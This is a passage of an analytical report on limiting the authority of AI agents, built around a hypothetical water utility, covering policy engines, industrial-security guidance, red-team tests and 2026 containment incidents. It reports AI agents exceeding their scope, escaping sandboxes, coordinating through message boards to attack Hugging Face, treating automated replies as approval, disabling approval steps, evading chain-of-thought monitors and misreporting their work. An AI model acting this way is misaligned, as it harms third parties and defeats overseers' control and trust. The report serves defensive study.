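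*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Depending on *v*, the system allows the action, blocks it, or pauses it, for example to ask a person. The paper acknowledges that the system may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. For example, if ten policies each give a 10% chance of a violation, *v* is about 65%. The formula also treats the policies as independent, and two policies about the same pump probably aren't.

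Kaptein and colleagues note that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against a large set of real violations. The utility should therefore use only yes-or-no rules for dangerous effects, and they expect most policies to take that form anyway. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing such a system.

The approach also requires every step to be visible. An agent that writes and runs its own program may take many actions that the log records as one step. If that program can reach the maintenance system directly, it can close an order without the policy running.

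### Official guidance for industrial systems

Pumps, power networks and factory machines run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that direct physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives operators voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with contributions from seven other agencies in six countries.

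The guidance uses the Purdue Model, a common way to divide an industrial site into levels:

| Level | What is there | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Pressure gauge, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | Pump controller |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator's screens |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Stored readings from every pump |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems | Work orders, purchasing, email |

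Predictive models, which learn from past measurements, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse data exported from the industrial network. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because they can invent plausible but false information.

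The agencies recommend that the industrial network push readings out to the AI system, so the AI system needs no permanent connection into the network. This supports segmentation, the division of a network into zones with few connections between them. The utility's agent would regularly receive a copy of the pump pressures and would have no route back to the pump.

But segmentation wouldn't prevent the restart. When the agent closes the work order at level 4, the utility's rule sends the change to the controller at level 1 over an approved connection, so a firewall between the levels would let the message through. The engineers can find the problem only by checking what the message does.

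The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. They also recommend safe operating bounds for each device, an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and logs that distinguish the AI from other users and machines. They advise testing new systems on separate equipment first, including real hardware where physical effects matter.

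Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking every action when the policy engine stops working, at least where regulators require guarantees. That is sensible for purchasing, but a water system can become unsafe if nobody adjusts the pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC instead advise that AI-enabled processes fall back to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI system fails. The utility's policy engine can then block the agent while the old controller keeps the pressure safe.

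The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation, and that false alarms can distract them. The utility's staff would have to practise running the pumps without the agent, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

The Australian centre's 2026 guidance is stricter about where to use agents, recommending them only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. On that advice, an agent that handles supplier invoices may be acceptable, but one whose tool calls can restart a pump isn't, unless the utility first breaks the link between those calls and the pump.

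### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026, the US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of what advanced AI models can do to industrial equipment when people direct them to attack it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a manufacturing plant. The laboratory had separate network zones containing hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, operators' screens, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

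The firm used two models it did not name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report. The operators gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents. The models needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness or doing anything that could have a physical effect.

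The models met all eight of the firm's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes. Help Net Security reports that several specialists used to need days to do this kind of work.

A single gateway, a computer that connects the supervisory software to the machines, already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The devices accept commands from the gateway regardless of who is using it, much as Hardy's compiler used its own licence on behalf of any user. An attacker therefore only had to break into the gateway to command all 14 devices, but an action map that listed each device with its own login would not show this.

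Several barriers had some effect:

| Barrier | Result |
|---|---|
| Firewalls, network segmentation and protective software on computers | Delayed or blocked some actions, and flagged some unusual activity |
| A controller's own refusal | Rejected a stop command at first |
| A local-control setting on a motor | Prevented a remote start in one run |

The models often changed methods or found another route. The third barrier resembles the switch beside pump 7. It held, but a single run is weak evidence. A switch that someone has to turn by hand should be harder to bypass than a setting that software can change.

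Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that Booz Allen chose both the test's environment and its objectives, and that other researchers would need to repeat the test to establish how widely the results apply. People approved every exploit and every potentially physical action, so the test doesn't show what the models would have done unattended. It also doesn't show that approval would stop a model intent on going ahead, since the test's rules required the models to pause. People had also told the models to attack, so the test provides no evidence that an agent with an ordinary maintenance job would try anything similar.

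It does suggest how little time a utility might have if an attacker used such a model. Suppose an intruder reached the utility's control zone in 16 minutes, as in the fastest reported run, and then began raising the pressure from 3.6 bar. With the rate limit, the pressure would take at least another 45 minutes to reach the ceiling. Without the limit, the operators would have only the time the pump takes to speed up. The limit helps only if the intruder can't rewrite it, so the utility should keep it on a device that nobody can reprogram over the network.

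Help Net Security reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states over six months, causing pressure loss and flooding. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. In May, the industrial security company Dragos described an intruder who had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to search the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment, although Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached it.

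### Links missing from the map

The strongest objection to action maps is that nobody can be sure they are complete. An old site may contain rules that a retired engineer wrote decades ago. In an April survey, Booz Allen (2026) asked respondents for the two biggest obstacles to "zero trust" (checking every request, even from inside the network) in operational technology. Old equipment that can't support modern controls came first, at 56%. Only 15% chose limited visibility of devices and the connections between them, but the other 85% didn't necessarily have complete maps, because a company may not know which connections it has missed.

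Watching the agent won't reveal every link either. The pump restarts only if the pressure is low when the order closes, so the agent might close a hundred orders without restarting it. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining several sources of evidence. Program analysis can show what a tool might do, execution records show what it has done, and developers can describe what happens inside an outside service. If engineers can't inspect the service's code, they can try the tool in isolation and watch what it sends out and what changes.

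Zhou and Zhang would mark the effect as uncertain where doubt remains. The utility can then treat an uncertain link to a dangerous device as real until someone has checked it, and refuse any tool call that isn't on the map. This blocks some useful work, but makes a gap in the map more likely to cause a delay than an injury.

An interlock reduces the need for a complete map. The switch beside pump 7 works even if the restart comes from a rule that nobody remembers. But it protects only that pump, and the engineers can install such a switch only where they have recognised a danger. They could start with the machines instead of the agent, list the worst thing each machine can do, and check that an interlock prevents it. They would then have to trace the agent's paths in detail only for effects that no interlock covers, such as a contractor's crew closing the wrong valve.

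An agent that can write and run any program is much harder to map, because the list of its possible actions has no clear end. For high-risk uses, Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution or confining it to an isolated environment. The utility's maintenance agent can order a bearing without writing or running its own programs.

### Tools and rules that change

A complete map can go out of date without any change to the agent. Suppose the maintenance system's supplier releases an update that makes the system close an order once all its parts have arrived. The agent's permission to order parts now lets it affect the pump, even though the ordering tool has not changed. The utility's own engineers could create the same path by adding a rule to the control system.

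Zhou and Zhang propose comparing the code, developers' descriptions and observed network traffic of each new version of a tool with those of the previous version. If the comparison reveals a new effect, a person would decide whether the existing permission still covers the tool. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do this without a lot of manual work.

The utility can also use its supplier contracts. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend requiring suppliers to state where their products contain AI, to report signs that the AI may give bad advice or take inappropriate actions, and to let the operator switch AI features off. They also suggest asking whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. If the utility controls when updates are installed, it can check the map before installing each one.

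Someone has to be responsible for the map, because the information in it comes from different teams. The purchasing department knows about the supplier's update, the control-room engineers know about the restart rule, and the software team knows what the agent can do. In the Booz Allen survey, 44% of respondents named fragmented governance across office systems, industrial systems and outside operators as one of the two biggest obstacles. The utility could require approval from the map's owner before anyone changes a tool or an automatic rule on a path to a marked effect.

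### When the readings are false

The 45 minutes are no use if the operator's screen still shows 3.6 bar. During the Booz Allen test, a model recognised that the gateway could let it send real commands to the controllers and also put false readings on the operators' screens. Eurasia Review cautions that the model inferred this ability, and that the test didn't show false measurements deceiving an operator. Still, the gateway gave access to both commands and displays, so a utility with a similar gateway can't rely on the screen to reveal a bad command.

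False readings can also mislead an agent that is working properly. If a faulty sensor reads 2.9 bar, the agent may reasonably propose more pressure. The operator sees the same reading and agrees, so the approval adds no new information. An electronic interlock that relies on that sensor would fail too.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against their own senses and other sources, such as vibration, temperature or voltage measurements. A second pressure sensor helps only if its signal reaches the operator by a separate route, because an intruder in a shared gateway can falsify both readings. A mechanical gauge beside the pump is harder to falsify remotely, but someone has to go and look at it. A mechanical relief valve needs neither a reading nor a person, because the water pressure pushes it open.

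Records that people rely on later need the same protection. Eurasia Review describes a factory whose machines still run after an intrusion, but whose customers can't trust the inspection records. At the water utility, the pumps might run normally while nobody knows whether the previous night's disinfection readings are genuine. If the agent can edit those readings, the map should mark editing them as dangerous even though it moves no machinery, because staff use the readings to decide whether the water is safe to drink. The utility could have the instruments write to a log that the agent can only read, and test stored water samples whenever it doubts the log.

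## The case for relying on the model's judgement, and the case for withholding authority

Every control described so far compares an action with something a person wrote down beforehand, such as a permission, a label or a pressure ceiling. An action can pass all these checks and still be a bad idea. Some people conclude that the model's own judgement has to cover what the rules miss. Others would withhold the authority to act unless somebody can show that the model or the limit is reliable.

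### Permitted but wrong

The invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription passes every check but commits the company to a contract nobody asked for. OpenAI compares the agent with an employee, who would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask a manager, and with conventional software, which would stop because a renewal matches none of its rules. The agent can adapt to the unexpected, as an employee can, but it may not notice that it has gone beyond its task.

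Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, put this gap into symbols. Let α be the action the agent proposes, *R*(α) the result of the access check, and *I* the set of actions the agent's owner actually wants. An attacker succeeds without breaking any permission when

*R*(α) = Valid and α ∉ *I*.

The renewal meets the same condition, even though no attacker was involved. A program can compute *R*(α) from a list, but *I* is mostly in the owner's head, and the owner of the invoice agent had probably never thought about subscriptions.

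Kaul and colleagues would narrow the gap with more rules. In their design, AgentBound, the owner signs a policy on how the agent should behave, and each outside service describes what its actions do and whether anyone can reverse them. A program combines both with the ordinary permission check and applies the strictest of the three results. A refund within the agent's limit might still have to wait for a manager.

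Rules enforced outside the model can block the actions the owner foresaw. For example, a rule that the agent may pay only against an approved purchase order would stop it from paying for an unapproved subscription renewal. But the agent could still renew by answering the vendor's reminder with "Yes, please continue our plan", because a payment rule doesn't apply to an email.

Fixed rules work least well when the harm comes only from what a message says. The water utility's agent is allowed to write to contractors. If it tells a repair crew that pump 7 is isolated when it isn't, the message goes to the right people, contains no secrets and changes no machine. To catch the error, the mail system would have to interpret the sentence and compare it with the state of the pump. The utility could restrict the agent to standard replies, but then the agent couldn't answer unanticipated questions.

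Some tasks also have steps that nobody can list in advance. Suppose the supervisor asks why the pressure in the east of town drops every evening. Depending on what it finds first, the agent may need meter readings, valve records, notices of road works or a contractor's recollection of a repair. Silverlock's design needs a permission template for each kind of task, and the template for this one would either allow many steps that turn out to be wrong or leave out the one that solves the problem.

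In cases like these, unless a person reads every step, only the model can consider what an action means before it happens. That is the best argument for relying on its judgement. OpenAI's advice to developers comes close to this position, because it leaves the model to decide when to ask or check first. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. They also tell it to ask the user when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it gets stuck or when the user has to make a decision, and to check before doing anything irreversible.

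OpenAI doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone, though. Its security guide recommends limiting the invoice agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval of new commitments. Someone still has to define what counts as a new commitment, or let the model decide.

### How well models resist manipulation

Anthropic's July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5 are among the best published for prompt injection. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes one test by the security firm Gray Swan that used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and on-screen applications. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. The table shows the success rate for an attacker with 15 attempts. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

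| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Someone attacking the utility could send far more than 15 emails. In a Gray Swan test from November 2025, covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some tasks seem to resist even repeated attacks. A buyer therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using only the success rate for one.

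Anthropic also tested agents that use a web browser. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios with a setting called Auto Mode. Auto Mode adds two layers of software outside the model. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. The zero success rate therefore reflects the model and its external controls together. Without the safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.93% of the time, a better result than Opus 5's, but Sonnet 5 did worse in Gray Swan's test. A model's ranking evidently depends on the attacks used. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can do much worse once attackers adapt to it.

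The true failure rate may be above zero even if a test of 129 scenarios finds no failures. When *n* independent and realistic trials produce no failures, the true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 129 trials.

### How well models stay within their task

A model that resists an attacker's instructions may still go beyond what its own instructions allow. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Mythos 5 also came second in the injection table, so a company that chose it for its resistance to hostile emails would have learned little about whether it stays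 within its limits.

The rate fell in later versions, to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3%. This is good evidence that training can change such behaviour quickly, at least in tests like these. But Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

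In September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test in which the newer model did worse. The institute gave OpenAI's models security work in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the scope of the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install:

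| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the figures describe the models' conduct without that protection. Part of the increase may come from Astra being more capable, since completing an attack takes skill. Capability probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also carried out various unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. Some of these involved only words, such as using fake accounts to argue against security reviews that were correct.

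AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

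OpenAI's guidance tells models to ask, but asking achieved nothing here because the attack could go ahead without a real answer. If software outside the model had held the attack until a person approved it, Astra's interpretation of the reply wouldn't have mattered. AISI warns that the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation, although it thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside one.

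OpenAI, however, says that in its own alignment tests Astra tended to break security and safety rules less than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, Astra received 34 of the more serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate of about one in 1,600 tasks, a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year would see about six such flags a year. In one flagged case, Astra enabled every available action, turned off the approval that each action normally needed, and then scheduled an automated job.

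Both sets of results could be right. A model may behave better in most office work and worse in the security work that AISI simulated. A utility that wants to rely on a model's judgement would need tests that resemble its own use, with the same tools and pressures.

### A model held back for exceeding its task

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes went beyond the task without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

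OpenAI therefore treated staying in scope as a condition of release, and was prepared to give up a launch over it. This is encouraging for people who want to rely on the model's judgement, because the developer tested for the right quality and acted on the result. It also shows that models don't automatically get better at staying in scope with each new version. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long jobs, but it may also make the agent readier to go beyond its scope without permission.

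OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes its system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. So on OpenAI's tests, the successor that met OpenAI's bar behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, which had completed attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs. OpenAI set that bar itself, and a customer with stricter needs has to set another.

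### Leaving the authority out

The case for withholding authority begins with uses for which no test result now available would justify relying on the model's judgement. Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it. A factory that can do without a toxic solvent, for example, should stop using it rather than rely on masks. The equivalent for an agent is not to give it the password, the tool or the data.

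Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to grant each permission. Suppose the utility would accept one wrongful disclosure of the medical-needs list in 10,000 jobs. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was no higher, and a new set of trials whenever the model changed. If the model can recognise a test, more trials may not help, because they may not represent its behaviour in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

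An external limit may be no easier to verify than the model. In AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes that a setup error had given both models more initial access than AISI intended. The models also had their cyber safeguards disabled, and the test doesn't show that they could evade a capable security team. Still, a utility that relies on an ordinary office network to keep its agent away from the pumps should want better evidence that the network would do so.

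The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and its partner agencies hold a version of this view when they advise against using agents for sensitive work, as do CISA and the ACSC when they rule out language models for safety decisions in industrial plants. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, urges organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively. His advice is about systems that AI might attack, but the same reasoning applies to agents themselves.

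Organisations that work closely with these models have also withheld access from them. AISI ran its network test without internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Both had earlier had agents act against outside systems. Willison found this "entirely unsurprising" in AISI's case, because the institute had given its agents internet access and disabled their cyber classifiers. Waseem Ahmed, a security engineer quoted by SecurityBrief UK, would have everyone withhold open internet access by default and grant it only when a task needs it.

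### What each side can answer

Withholding authority from an agent has drawbacks, including some loss of safety. If the agent can't open the medical-needs list, a person has to check it before every shut-off, and that person will eventually be busy and forget. The utility should compare the agent with that person rather than with a perfect process. In security work, Mozilla says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in its scans of the Firefox browser. A developer that refuses to let such a model search its code may leave flaws for an attacker to find.

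Anthropic's restrictions suggest that it is easy to withhold too much. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. In early testing, these classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's did, and Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped work without making anyone safer. When the classifiers block a request, an older model answers it, so the user loses some capability but still gets a response.

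Withholding authority also has limits. An agent with no tools can still persuade an operator to use a wrong pump setting, and to prevent this the utility would have to stop asking it for advice as well. Staff who lose a useful agent may also paste the same records into a chatbot that nobody supervises. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed alternatives.

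People who favour the model's judgement can add that no company proves its employees reliable before giving them a company card. It checks their references, starts them on small jobs and trusts them with more as they do well. The comparison is only partly fair because copies of a model, unlike employees, all share the same weaknesses, so an email that deceives one may deceive many. Employees who exceed their authority may also act slowly, or hesitate out of embarrassment or fear of losing their job, which gives the company time to find out.

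The hardest problem for the case for relying on the model's judgement is that the judgement itself can fail. The invoice agent's mistake is failing to notice that a renewal is a new commitment, so an instruction to ask before making new commitments doesn't help. Good judgement can make such failures rarer, and it may be the best protection available in emails and other free text. But it can't put an upper limit on the damage when it fails, which is why the expected-loss argument favours a cap.

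The two positions therefore suit different actions. The utility can let the agent choose its own steps when a mistake would do little harm or could be reversed, such as in a search for the cause of a pressure drop using harmless records. If a mistake could injure someone or expose the medical-needs list, the utility should withhold the authority until it has a limit it can test. The invoice agent falls in between, and could investigate the lapsing subscription and draft the renewal as long as a person has to sign it.

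### Safety cases

A safety case puts these pieces into one argument that other people can check. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and AISI has been adapting them to AI since 2024, focusing on the risk that people lose control of a system.

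The context is an essential part of the definition. A developer can't write one safety case for a model that covers both invoices and pumps. For the medical-needs list, a safety case from the utility might have three parts:

| Part | Claim | Evidence the utility would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model rarely tries to send the list to an outsider | The developer's tests, repeated with the utility's own tools and emails |
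| Containment | If it tries, the mail system blocks the message | Attempts to send the list using the agent's real credentials, including reworded and divided versions |
| Monitoring | If a message gets out, someone stops the agent before it sends more | Drills that time how long this takes |

OpenAI combines the same kinds of protection. In its September 2026 account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says its safeguards must cover harm from malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, both during development and before deployment. For GPT-6.2, thezvi quotes the company as saying it had expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of models during training and evaluation.

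The parts don't matter equally in every case. Monitoring can't retrieve a list that has reached a contractor, so that case depends mostly on containment. Monitoring can do more about a slow rise in water pressure, but only if someone acts on the alarm. Mint reports that when an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. At the utility, the pressure could have reached its ceiling in 45 minutes, before a response that slow.

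A safety case also has to show that its parts don't fail together. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They did so largely in tests that instructed them to, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at it in some tests than GPT-6 Astra. If the same model is both more inclined to exceed its task and better at hiding it, the utility can't estimate how often both will happen by multiplying the small rate at which the model exceeds its task by the small rate at which monitoring misses it. A limit in the mail system doesn't depend on what the model writes about its plans, so it strengthens the safety case more than a second monitor that reads those plans would.

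If the utility can't fill in a row with evidence, it can narrow the agent's authority until it can support the remaining claims. Both sides could accept that procedure and still disagree about how much authority would be left, because they expect different answers to two factual questions. Those who would withhold authority doubt that enforced limits hold when a capable agent tries to get around them, while those who would rely on the model's judgement doubt that limits can be tight enough to prevent serious harm and still let the agent do useful work.

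## Do the limits hold when an agent works around them?

Four incidents from 2026 offer some evidence on whether enforced limits hold. In each, some agents that were being tested or trained used the internet in ways nobody had approved. AISI had set no limit on where its agents could go online (*Incident Report*), and Anthropic and a testing partner had set one wrongly (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI's agents got around the limits it had in place, first over the summer (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) and again in September (reported by Mint).

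| Incident and state of the limit | Intended limit | What happened | How and when it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: never set | None on internet use; a sandbox kept agents away from AISI's own systems | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | A general security alert, up to three days after the first action; AISI stopped every run within an hour | Narrower network access, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |
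| Anthropic, from April: set wrongly | No internet access | In six runs, models broke into the systems of three organisations | A review of old test records, about three months after the earliest case | More monitoring, stricter checks on testing partners |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July: circumvented | No direct internet access, no contact between separate agents | Agents pooled their methods, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | A security alert on 19 July, 11 days after agents had regained internet access | Removal of a shared service, independent network barriers, wider monitoring |
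| OpenAI, September: circumvented | Restricted internet access | An agent in a training run got round the restriction | An alert after 15 minutes; OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later | No internet access when training of the most capable models resumed |

### The limit AISI never set

AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools and would have the same access as a human attacker. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

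Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, most of them in one long effort by a single agent. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI had already given the agent all the access it used, so it didn't need to escape from the sandbox.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than anyone intended to authorise. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent breaks through a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did. The distinction is useful for the water utility because a stronger sandbox wouldn't stop its maintenance agent from misusing the mail access it already has. But Anthropic's incidents don't fit neatly into either category, because Anthropic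 had intended there to be a barrier and its models didn't have to break one.

### The limit Anthropic set wrongly

Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The task was to break into a fictional company's network, so the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

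Three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued.
- Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and published the package.
- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in.

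The mistake removed the external limit, and the false statement in the prompt gave the models a reason to ignore evidence that would otherwise have made them stop. The utility could make the same mistake by connecting its agent to the real purchasing system while telling the agent that the system is a test copy.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it also acknowledged two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic says its pre-release audits found no sign of misalignment this severe.

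Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed them either. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It has since resumed both with additional controls.

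### The limits OpenAI's agents got around

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service that did. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on the service, and by the end of the month they had got it to send requests to the internet for them.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The staff leading the response didn't understand why the message board mattered.

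The next day, agents were online again and had built a new board. OpenAI had fixed individual flaws, but the agents could still write to a shared service that had its own route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack publicly three days before OpenAI's own alert. An independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

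Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September failure supports this view, since it happened after OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls. Still, an alert after 15 minutes is a large improvement on one after 11 days. The AISI and Anthropic incidents support the view less, because an ordinary network block would have closed the routes those agents used.

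### What the tests imply for ordinary use

In all three summer incidents, the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally get, and most of the agents involved had instructions to attack something. About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, while Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two organisations counted different things, and neither figure predicts how often a maintenance agent would misbehave.

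In the earlier calculation of expected losses, *p* was the share of tasks that go wrong and *q* the share of those in which the cap fails. The incidents are poor evidence about *p* but better evidence about *q*, because a gap in a network exists regardless of why an agent uses it. OpenAI's agents found gaps in an environment that its staff had tested beforehand, and a water utility can't assume its network is stronger. A less capable or less persistent agent might not find such gaps, so *q* also depends on the model.

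The behaviour also began without instructions to attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent whose task on 8 May was to complete a spreadsheet. The task linked to Google Drive documents that the agent couldn't open, so it looked for a way round this and tried to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing data file, left the first note on the message board.

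Tasks that seemed impossible were also important later. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Impossible tasks also come up in ordinary workplaces, for example if a supervisor gives the water agent a work order that refers to a manual behind a broken link. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask in such cases. The utility can also limit each job to a fixed number of steps, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked.

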